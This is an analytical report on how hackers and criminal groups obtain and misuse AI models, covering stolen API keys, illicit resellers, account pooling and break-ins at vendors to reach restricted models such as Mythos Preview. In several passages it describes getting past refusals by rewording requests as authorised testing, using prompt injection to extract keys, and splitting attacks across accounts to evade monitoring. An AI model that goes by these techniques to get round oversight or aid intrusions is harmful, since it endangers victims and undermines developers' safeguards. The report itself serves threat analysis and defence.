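# How state-linked hackers and criminal groups obtain and misuse advanced AI models

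## Background: how models are held, who attacks, and what counts as evidence

The attackers who misuse advanced AI models include government spies, extortion gangs, fraudsters and people working alone. They use models to research targets, write malicious software and look for flaws in other people's programs. Since late 2025, investigators have also documented models carrying out long stretches of a break-in. Some attackers open an account to use a model, while others steal access, buy it from a thief, build an imitation of a model or download one that its maker gives away. How attackers obtain a model largely determines how much control the developer keeps and how much anyone else learns about the attack.

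Hackers' use of AI is no longer news. The title of a September 2026 ITPro article, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at the Google team that tracks hackers. The open questions are which models hackers use, how they get them and what difference the models make.

### Hosted models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

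The developers of most frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, keep the weights private. Such a hosted model runs on the developer's or a partner's servers, and customers send it text over the internet and get text back. They log in or use an API key, a secret string that gives software access to the model and identifies whose account to bill. The developer of a restricted model runs it internally or offers it only to selected users. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

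A model is separate from the program people use to reach it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run on the user's own computer, while the models' weights stay on the developers' servers. These programs let a model work as an AI agent, meaning it acts in repeated steps, using software tools and reading the results. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who collected other people's Claude installations. He could use them to send requests to Anthropic, but he did not have a copy of the model.

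Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use. One of them, refusal training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests by changing its weights, so any copy of the weights includes it. Others, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that when a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, its server-side measures no longer reach every user, and people with the weights can often undo the refusal training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task when AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

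Refusals are not very strong in hosted models either. The man with the copied installations left records of more than 1,000 sessions, in which Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex one. In most cases he got round them by rewording the request as authorised security testing. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that criminal hacking and legitimate security work look identical without further context. That seems right for a single request, but a developer that runs the model can also look across many sessions, notice what an account is doing and close it. The developer can't do this when attackers run the weights themselves.

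### Who attacks, and what they want from a model

State-linked groups are hackers whom investigators tie to a government, as employees, contractors or tolerated allies. Most of those on record as misusing AI are spies who want to keep collecting information unnoticed. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that groups associated with China and North Korea are particularly interested in finding software flaws. One of them, APT45, used AI for tedious and fairly skilled work. It sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Google judged that such a stock of attack code would be impractical to manage without AI.

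This category has no clear boundary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation whose Chinese-speaking operators probably live in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a Chinese security company. Outsiders can hardly tell whether such people are contractors, recruits or freelancers hoping for a job. Investigators therefore usually state how confident they are in an attribution, their judgement of who was behind an attack.

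Extortion groups steal data and threaten to publish it, while fraud groups sell card details or impersonate people. Both depend on having many victims, so they want models to help them sort stolen passwords and understand unfamiliar networks quickly, which lets them handle more victims at once. They also want access to AI that they can sell. If they use a stolen access key themselves, someone else pays for the computing and the attack appears under the owner's name.

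Lone operators may be seeking money or, if they are hacktivists, attacking a political target. They mostly lack skill or time, and they use the model to make up for it. Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. One reason is that agentic offensive frameworks, software that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in, are now free to download.

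By contrast, *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), from the security company Cisco Talos, reports that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI does for them. One novice, who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, wanted to use them to flood websites with traffic. He got a basic tool out of a model, then spent session after session arguing with it over repairs. The two findings can be reconciled by looking at how each company chose its cases. Anthropic picked its most notable ones, so its lone operators are those who succeeded, while Talos used whatever logs attackers had left behind, including records of failures.

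These attackers do not seem to have new goals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Google found that they most often use models for ordinary research and troubleshooting.

### The routes compared

Attackers have several alternatives to using an account in their own name. An illicit reseller sells access to a hosted model without the developer's permission, often through stolen or fraudulent accounts. A vendor here means any company with its own access to a model, such as one that tests models or builds products on them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities.

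| Route | What the attacker ends up holding | Safeguards that remain | Can the developer see or stop the use? | Resources needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or resold access | A login, session or API key; no weights | All of them, inside the model and on the servers | Yes, once it can tell the thief from the rightful owner | Very little: an exposed key or a reseller's fee |
| Entry through a vendor | The vendor's access, possibly to a restricted model; no weights | Those the developer applies to that vendor, perhaps looser for testers | Yes, though the traffic looks like a trusted partner's | The skill to break into a company |
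| Weight theft | The complete model | Refusal training, until the thief removes it | No, once the weights have left | A break-in at a well-defended developer, then hardware to run a very large model |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the original's abilities | Only those the copier chooses to add | It can spot and block the mass questioning, but not the use of the copy | Many accounts, a great many queries, and computing power for training |
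| Open-weight adaptation | A complete model, obtained openly | Refusal training, until the user removes it | No, if the attacker runs it privately | A download, hardware, and some skill to adapt it |

The evidence for these routes is very uneven. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (February 2026) says the company had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced groups usually tied to states. It had seen private companies frequently try to extract a model's abilities through its answers. In May, Google still described frontier models as highly resilient to direct compromise, but the software around them as vulnerable. Attackers have tried to get in through that software. One criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a pre-release Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed.

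Many attackers don't need a frontier model. Uren argues that a good open-weight model running on the attacker's own machine would now be enough for routine hacking.

Cost seldom stops attackers from using advanced models. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack, in which a model processes 100 million tokens (fragments of words), would cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the prices that the models' makers advertise for running them. An attacker who rents an open-weight model this way has a host who could monitor the activity. To avoid that, the attacker must run the model on their own hardware or hijack someone else's. SecurityBrief reported in September 2026 that Google had described an intruder who entered a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services and sought higher quotas for graphics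 hardware.

An attacker may not know which row of the table applies to the model they are using. The February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes underground services that advertise their own model but pass requests to commercial ones. A seller's description is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker used.

### Grades of evidence

Claims about hackers and AI rest on five grades of evidence: observations by outside investigators, disclosures by the developer alone, inferences from traces, laboratory tests, and forecasts. Each grade applies to an individual claim, so one case can contain several grades.

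The case of the copied Claude installations is close to the best evidence available. The attacker ran his agents on a hacked server. Its owner noticed, downloaded his whole working directory and gave it to researchers at OALABS, a firm with no stake in either model. The researchers could read his prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' own running notes. The logs document break-ins at 14 or more companies but do not show whether he made any money. Cisco Talos also worked from prompt logs, which tools for hosted models leave on the user's machine. Evidence this good depends on attackers' mistakes, so it probably over-represents careless attackers, though Talos found some very able people among them.

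Developers themselves disclosed most of the large operations on record. A developer can see activity that nobody else can, such as one account's work against dozens of victims, but outsiders cannot check its reading of the logs. Sometimes a second source confirms part of a case. For example, Anthropic described Russian-linked spies who attacked hotel guests through the WiFi, a technique Microsoft had already reported in July 2026. Microsoft's report makes the hotel attacks more certain, but Anthropic is still the only source for what AI contributed to them.

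When nobody has the logs, investigators rely on what the attack left behind. The best-known example, in Google's May tracker, is a criminal group's script for getting past two-factor authentication, the second login step, in a popular administration tool. The script exploited a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. It did not believe that the model was its own Gemini, and named no other. The script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score, which are good evidence that a model wrote it but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. For that, Google relied on the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Language models are good at spotting such flaws and conventional scanners miss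 them, but a human could also have found this one.

In laboratory tests, by contrast, the testers know exactly which model they ran and what it did. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A good score shows that a model can complete these tasks under easy conditions, but not whether any criminal has used a model to do similar things.

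Forecasts are the weakest grade of evidence, though some have held up. In 2025 the NCSC thought it highly likely that AI tools would enable more state and non-state actors to carry out intrusions by 2027. By September 2026 Anthropic was describing AI-run attacks by every class of actor it had investigated. Readers cannot retrace the agency's reasoning because its judgements draw partly on classified intelligence, as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains. A forecast can also be made before the predicted change is visible. On 3 November, Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

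### What developers see, and what they publish

A developer can see misuse of its own service but hardly any use of models that people have downloaded. Talos watched one attacker abandon a model that refused a request and switch to an uncensored version, which complied. If the first model was hosted, its developer would have seen a refusal and no further requests, just as it would if the safeguard had stopped the attacker.

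This tilts the record towards hosted models. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, which are hosted. That may well be true of hackers generally, but Talos drew on logs from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and such logs would lean towards hosted models whatever other hackers used.

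Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They show what has happened at least once, but not how often. Claude's frequent appearance in published cases doesn't show that attackers prefer it, because Anthropic publishes long accounts of its cases, while a company that publishes nothing isn't counted. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026, though this finding covers only what its own monitoring could catch.

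Google has a somewhat wider view. It runs Gemini, but it also owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in, so it sees attacks that used other developers' models. The November 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers non-Google tools as well as Gemini. Investigators working from the victim's side may still be able to tell that a model was involved but not which one, as happened with the two-factor script.

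## Stolen accounts, stolen keys and resold access

Attackers who take over someone else's access to a frontier model can use the model without paying or giving a name. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. Sysdig, a cloud security company, compares it to cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and dates the first documented LLMjacking attacks to mid-2024. A market for stolen access has since developed, and Anthropic reports that AI access is increasingly the sole target of some criminal groups.

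The thieves take two kinds of credential, API keys and session tokens. A program sends an API key with each request, so anyone who copies the key can send requests too. A session token is a string that a website gives a browser after login so the user doesn't have to log in again. A thief who loads a copied token into another browser is logged in without needing the password or the second login step.

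### How keys and logins leak

Many keys leak because programmers leave them in public code, in the installation files of phone apps, on websites, and in containers (packages of software that others can download and run). Anthropic says attackers search all these places constantly. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for credentials.

Attackers also look for AI systems that companies have connected to the internet without proper protection. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that researchers at Pillar Security discovered with decoy systems. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The researchers linked the campaign to three connected actors, who together found exposed systems, checked them and sold access to them. Because the decoys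 recorded only attempts, little can be inferred from the figure about how many real systems the attackers got into.

Other credentials come from computers infected with infostealers, malicious software that copies saved logins, tokens and keys and sends them to its operator. People often install one by accident, for instance with a pirated game. The identity company Okta examined stolen data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. A seller had given the data away on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. In *Signing in without actually signing in*, Okta reports finding 561 Anthropic session tokens, 164 of them unexpired, and 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services.

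Okta also concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, but this is true only if Google logins count as AI-related. Those logins were on 4,144 machines, and they open a person's email as well as Gemini. Anthropic tokens were on 404 machines, about 7% of the total. An unexpired token may also fail if the owner's employer has reset the account or accepts connections only from its own network. Even so, these tokens all came from one fairly small collection that was available for free.

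Infostealer operators have started to look for AI credentials. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some now target the settings files of coding assistants, which may hold API keys in plain text. AI models can also help attackers collect credentials. In a case from the second quarter of 2026, an intruder in a company's cloud account gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions, and within six hours had planned, built and run a campaign to harvest credentials in bulk. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* (Morris) adds that Google separately found a system in which AI agents managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets. These were credentials of many kinds, and neither report states how many gave access to AI services.

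#### The LiteLLM compromise

A thief can collect many keys at once by attacking software that handles them. LiteLLM is a gateway program that connects a company's software to several developers' models, and it needs a key for each developer. In late March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM and several other popular code projects.

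Google Threat Intelligence Group found that TeamPCP got in through tampered software packages and malicious code changes submitted to the projects. TeamPCP then planted a program that stole credentials from the systems other companies use to build their software. These included cloud keys and GitHub tokens, which give access to code stored on GitHub. TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups.

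Google's incident responders worked on numerous break-ins connected with this activity, so the theft of credentials is well documented. There is less evidence about AI keys. Google said the compromise could expose a considerable number of them because so many companies use LiteLLM, but it gave no count and described no attack that used a key taken in the compromise.

Attackers can also steal keys from a LiteLLM installation without tampering with LiteLLM itself. Anthropic saw several attackers do this at companies that build services on top of AI models. They used prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into text that a model reads, to make the systems reveal the keys.

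### From the thief to the buyer

Stolen credentials eventually stop working, so thieves check them before using or selling them. Some of the groups Anthropic investigated tested cloud keys in batches and graded what they found by resale value. Sellers also offer software that automatically checks whether a stolen session is still valid (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*).

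Brokers then sell the working credentials. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes one who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The seller was new to the forum, but buyers quickly showed interest and other members vouched for the service. Some shops imitate ordinary online retailers by offering round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees, according to Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*.

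A buyer may be an attacker or an illicit reseller. Resellers put many stolen keys behind their own gateway, give each customer a new key for that gateway, and pass the customer's requests on to the real model. When one stolen key runs out or stops working, they swap in another, and the customer may not notice. Google calls these gateways "LLM Mixers". Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google's investigators have begun to see a division of labour between the people who break in and the people who run the gateways.

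Kirk found sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90% off official prices. Google's threat researchers found discounts of up to 97%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the first account.

Average underground marketplace prices for AI accounts have nevertheless more than doubled this year, according to Mitchell and Morris, who both cite Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 2026 tracker. Mitchell ties the rise to strong demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin. The rise is compatible with the discounts, since a login can double in price and still cost a small fraction of a subscription. Neither Mitchell nor Morris gives a starting price, and the average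 could also have risen because sellers now list more of the expensive products. The doubling is good evidence that AI access has become more valuable to criminals, but it doesn't reliably show how much more of it they use.

The trade began before the price rise. When GPT-4 was still a leading model, the security company eSentire found sellers offering about 400 stolen AI accounts a day, and one shop sold API keys from $15 each, according to Dark Reading's *Criminal Hackers Add GenAI Credentials to Underground Markets*.

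#### Resellers who don't steal keys

Many cheap services run on the free credit that cloud companies and AI developers offer new customers, rather than on stolen keys. Kirk describes a reseller of Claude access that stockpiled $100 sign-up bonuses from Amazon's cloud business. A configuration mistake revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Another reseller claimed to run on credits meant for start-ups, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic.

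Collecting credit on this scale takes many accounts, so bots fill in the sign-up forms. In one month Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts to register with a single AI video company, all from 251 internet addresses.

Some customers of these services aren't hackers and just want a lower bill. Others live where the developers don't offer their models, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use these services to get round the restrictions. The size of the grey market is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks run on it. The market still helps attackers, who can hide among hundreds of harmless customers on the same gateway.

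#### Resellers who rob their customers

Buyers can become victims themselves. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The software customers installed to use the service also stole their logins for real Anthropic accounts, and the group sold those logins to other resellers.

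In a similar scheme, an attacker set up websites that offered discounted access to several frontier models and gave visitors fake versions of programs such as Claude Code. Each fake program copied every credential and logged-in session on the victim's computer. It also stayed installed, so if the victim noticed the theft, reset the account and logged in again, the program sent the new session to the attacker.

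These schemes supply the resale market with accounts taken from people who were trying to buy access there. They also give another reason to doubt attackers' claims about which model they used, since a customer of GTG-50021 could have sincerely but wrongly believed it was Claude.

### Resale value, computing and cover

According to Anthropic, a stolen AI credential gives an attacker something to resell, as well as compute and cover. The compute and cover matter more to someone who wants to carry out attacks.

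#### Computing at the victim's expense

Agents that work for hours send many requests, and when they run on a stolen key, the key's owner pays for all of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, based on break-ins that its Mandiant investigators handled in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes two incidents. In one, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. In the other, a reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use and left a single company with almost $1 million in costs.

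A company can receive such a bill even if it doesn't use AI. In Google's case of the intruder who switched on AI services in a victim's cloud account, the attack began with a GitHub access token left exposed. Mitchell reports that the intruder also installed software for accessing models and started up rented machines. In several incidents in Google's November report, the victims had also never activated the AI services that the attackers used.

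Such an intruder can use the account to call a hosted model, which the model's developer is in a position to notice. The intruder can also use it to rent hardware and load their own model, which only the cloud provider and the victim are in a position to notice. John Hultquist of Google told the Financial Times in September 2026 that both criminal and state-backed groups now break into companies' cloud servers to run their own models there.

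Hultquist also argues that cheap access gives attackers an economic advantage, because defenders pay full price for the same models. That is true for attacks that use a lot of computing. For smaller attacks the saving can hardly matter much, since a long simulated attack cost AISI less than $100. Attackers probably benefit more from hiding their identity.

#### A month on other people's keys

The clearest case of stolen access used as cover is GTG-50029, Anthropic's name for a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The month-long campaign relied entirely on stolen API keys.

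The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public containers for exposed keys and tested whether they worked. A second part of the tool sent requests to Claude through a relay on the hacktivist's side and switched from one key to another. This spread the attack's requests across the key owners' accounts, alongside the owners' own work. It also meant that cancelling one key would not have stopped the campaign.

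One hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Claude helped develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The attack worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist's AI agents took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacktivist combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and published a search service on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

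Anthropic is the only source for this account, and it does not say how it eventually connected the activity across the different keys. Because the keys were stolen, other people would have been billed for the hacktivist's activity and suspected of it. The stolen keys don't account for how far the hacktivist got, since a paid account would have given access to the same model. Other criminals, including affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, have switched to victims' keys in the middle of an attack.

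### Account pooling by China-linked groups

State-linked groups use some of the same methods. Google's May 2026 tracker describes two groups that it associates with China. One of them, UNC6201, tried to use a publicly available program that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The program is supposed to get through the puzzles and text-message codes that websites use to keep bots out. An attacker with a steady supply of such accounts loses little when a developer bans one.

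The other group, UNC5673, has targeted governments, mainly in South and Southeast Asia. Besides registering accounts, it used pooling software, which puts many accounts, in this case with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, behind one gateway. The gateway picks an account for each request. Members of a pool can share the cost and get past the limits on any single account. If a provider bans one account, the others still work.

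Google's evidence is about preparation. Google says that UNC6201 attempted to use the registration program, and it interprets UNC5673's choice of software as a sign that the group was building large-scale, disguised access. It does not link either group's pooled accounts to a particular break-in or say that the accounts were stolen. They may have been new accounts under false names, which would avoid the risk of a rightful owner noticing.

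### Which safeguards still apply

Refusals and filters work the same whichever key is used, so an attacker with a stolen key still has to persuade the model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

Stolen access weakens monitoring most, because monitoring depends on judging what an account does over many sessions. If a software company sends a model thousands of requests a day, some of them about security, a few hundred more from a thief will not change the overall pattern of use much. The account also has a real company's name and payment history.

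Pooling accounts can also hide an attack by splitting it up. A gateway can send requests to find a target through one account, requests to write attack code through another and requests to sort stolen data through a third. None of the three accounts then contains the whole attack, and each also carries requests from people who aren't involved in it. When the accounts are with different developers, no single developer can reconstruct the attack from its own logs.

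However, developers can detect a pool through its gateway. Google recommends that developers analyse data about the network infrastructure such gateways use, and says this has helped it disrupt misuse. The software also has legitimate uses, so a developer that finds a gateway still has to work out which of the people using it are attackers.

Victims often have trouble noticing the misuse, too. Hultquist points out that many companies have only just adopted AI and don't know how much use is normal, so they may mistake a sudden jump for enthusiasm among their own staff. They do notice very large jumps, at least once the bill arrives, so the known cases probably overrepresent resellers, who use up a victim's quota as fast as they can. A spy who sent a modest number of requests on a big company's key would add little to the bill and might never appear in the statistics.

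If the misuse is discovered, investigators will first find the key's owner. Kirk warns that stolen access makes it much harder for them to trace an attack to its source. The developer's log shows that customer's name and perhaps the address of a relay. The reseller may know more but has good reason not to help.

Bans are awkward for the same reason, because they cut off a paying customer while the thief moves to the next key. According to Okta, some AI providers instead log the affected user out everywhere and remove the payment card from the account. Before a theft, owners can limit the potential damage by setting a spending cap or restricting the key to their own network. The network restriction makes a copied key useless to most thieves.

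A stolen key gives access only to the models its owner is allowed to use. Most customers can't use restricted models, so criminals who want them have targeted the companies that test or build on them.

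## Break-ins at vendors to reach restricted models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to offer to the public. In testing, the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for flaws overnight and had working attack code in the morning, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

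### Who holds access besides the developer

A restricted model still has many users. Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and around 40 other organisations. In June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Each organisation has its own staff, contractors and passwords to protect. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said in an interview that thousands of people probably had access at the first companies alone, which made a leak nearly inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026).

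Evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for a developer, may be more valuable targets because some tests require a model with its safeguards switched off. Refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Claude models running without cyber safeguards in a third party's test environment, and Claude Mythos 5 running without them at Britain's AISI. An intruder who took over such an environment would have a more compliant model than ordinary customers get.

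Developers also depend on evaluators to set up these environments properly. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Claude models reached the open internet from four evaluations, all built by the same partner. Anthropic, which disclosed the tests between July and September, scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify them. Nobody broke in, but these cases show that a developer can miss a partner's mistake for some time, even when it has the transcripts.

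Other contractors may lack access to a restricted model but still know useful details, such as how the developer names its models and where it puts them online. Such details helped the forum members find Mythos Preview.

### How the group reached Mythos Preview

The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to look for information about unreleased models. Its bots searched GitHub and other sites for details that Anthropic and other companies had left on unsecured pages. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software because they had done contract work for a company that evaluates the models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report at length, says that Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons.

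The group still needed the model's online location, which they guessed from the format Anthropic had used for other models. Bloomberg's source said that details of this format had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps several leading AI developers train their models.

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, the gateway program that TeamPCP compromised in March. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a different criminal group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to get into Mercor and allegedly took around 4 terabytes of data. Much of the concern was about job candidates' personal information, but Mercor also handles data from AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

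The data stolen from Mercor helped the group work out where the model was, but they also needed a working login, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of the member who worked for the evaluator. Tom's Hardware therefore overstates Mercor's role when it concludes that Anthropic was breached because Mercor was. None of these reports links the forum members to the theft at Mercor.

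It is less clear whose security failed. The Next Web blames the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the vendor, but Anthropic may be more at fault than that implies. A server can check which models a login may use. If the contractor's login had covered only the models they were hired to test, the server should have returned an error when the group correctly guessed another model's address, so the login's permissions may have been too broad. Alternatively, the contractor may have been allowed to use Mythos Preview and let the others in, in which case the main problem looks like the vendor's supervision of its workers. The group had to guess the model's location, which suggests the first explanation, but Anthropic has not published enough detail to show which is right.

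### What Bloomberg saw and what Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg relied on one source, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, and on screenshots and a live demonstration of the model that the group provided. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access at the time. For most other details, including how the group found and used the model, the only public evidence is the source's account.

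An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment, and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. The spokesperson did not name the vendor or confirm that the report was true. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from Bloomberg, though it may have noticed something earlier without disclosing it.

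The group's purposes are known only from the same source, who said the members were interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them". They reportedly sent the model no cybersecurity prompts and asked for things like simple websites instead, to avoid detection by Anthropic. Because they had this motive, their harmless requests do not show that they would never make harmful ones.

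The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. If true, one evaluator's login would have given access to much of what Anthropic had not yet released, not just Mythos Preview. According to other outlets, Bloomberg's demonstration covered only Mythos. Anthropic's statement did not address the claim about other models.

How the case ended is unclear. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. On 27 May, Harris (2026), in *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group*, still distinguished what was known from what was being verified. Anthropic does not seem to have announced an outcome since. It presumably cut the group off soon after the story, but it has not said when, or whether anyone else got in the same way. Its finding of no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models up to August is consistent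 with the group's own account.

The episode embarrassed Anthropic partly because the forum members got access to Mythos while CISA, the US government's own cyber defence agency, was still waiting for it (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, 2026).

### A criminal goes after a pre-release Claude

The forum members may have wanted only novelty, but GTG-50020, Anthropic's name for a Russian-speaking criminal, was an extortionist. This attacker had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The attacker took roughly 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, then tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or by selling it on dark web forums.

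The attacker then turned to the AI industry, using much the same methods. The first known target was an AI vendor with an automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated system for running tests. The sandbox held credentials, which the attacker extracted through prompt injection. They included the API keys from several AI developers that the vendor used in its live business.

The attacker immediately switched to the stolen keys, using them to continue attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets. The attacker then ran a four-day campaign against roughly thirty AI companies from the same infrastructure, which sets the case apart from ordinary key theft. After finding one method that worked, the attacker repeated it against every target with slight changes for each.

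AI agents made this pace possible. For each target, the attacker wrote a file specifying what to attack, and a workflow passed the job to several agents working in parallel. The workflow then retested the agents' findings to check whether they gave real access, added those that did to a report, and moved on to the next company. In a second system, agents probed web applications and exploited the flaws they found without human supervision.

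The attacker's stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model, and they tried more than a dozen ways of getting it. Anthropic says that all of them failed and that the attacker never compromised Anthropic's own systems. It does not say how many of the thirty companies the attacker got into. If the attacker broke into many of them and still found no way to the model, Anthropic had probably restricted access to it very tightly. If most of the break-ins failed, the case is a much weaker test of those restrictions.

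Anthropic is the only source for this, and it has an interest in reporting that its unreleased models stayed out of reach, though it did not have to disclose that anyone had tried. It also reports that other groups have sought restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, which vet customers before giving them stronger models or looser safeguards.

### What an intruder gets, and for how long

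The Discord group used Mythos through a vendor's login but never held its weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access by revoking the login or closing the vendor's environment. The word "leaked" in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article could therefore mislead readers.

Revoking access does not undo what an intruder has already done with the model. Someone who has used it to find a flaw in a widely used program still knows about the flaw and still has any attack code the model wrote. The Discord group had access for about two weeks before Bloomberg's report. Given what Anthropic's untrained engineers got from the model in a night, two weeks would have been plenty of time for an intruder with worse intentions.

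On the other hand, an intruder who wants Mythos for its hacking ability has to ask it about hacking. The Discord group could stay inconspicuous because they only wanted a simple website. An extortionist's requests would stand out if they came through the login of a company that had no reason to look for software flaws. But a developer would find misuse hardest to recognise at the organisations most worth breaking into, because Project Glasswing's members received the model to look for flaws, and evaluators may routinely ask a model to carry out attacks.

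The advantage also shrinks with time. When Anthropic widened Project Glasswing in June, it said that many other AI companies might have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and might release them without similar safeguards. If so, breaking into a vendor puts an attacker some months ahead. That could matter a great deal to a spy agency with a particular target, but perhaps not much to a criminal who can make money with older models.

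### One success, one failure and no known state case

The hobbyists succeeded where GTG-50020, a capable and persistent criminal, failed. The most likely reason is that the hobbyists started with someone who already had an evaluator's permission, while GTG-50020 was an outsider with only stolen customer keys. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such attempts work. But knowing the right person may matter more than technical skill for this route, and state intelligence services have long experience of recruiting insiders.

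Nobody has publicly documented a state-linked group using a restricted model in this way. Lindner told Fortune that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. His only evidence was how easy it appeared to be, so this is a plausible guess. The lack of a known case is not strong evidence against him. The public learned of the Discord group because someone with inside knowledge talked to a reporter and the group gave a demonstration, whereas a spy would keep such access secret.

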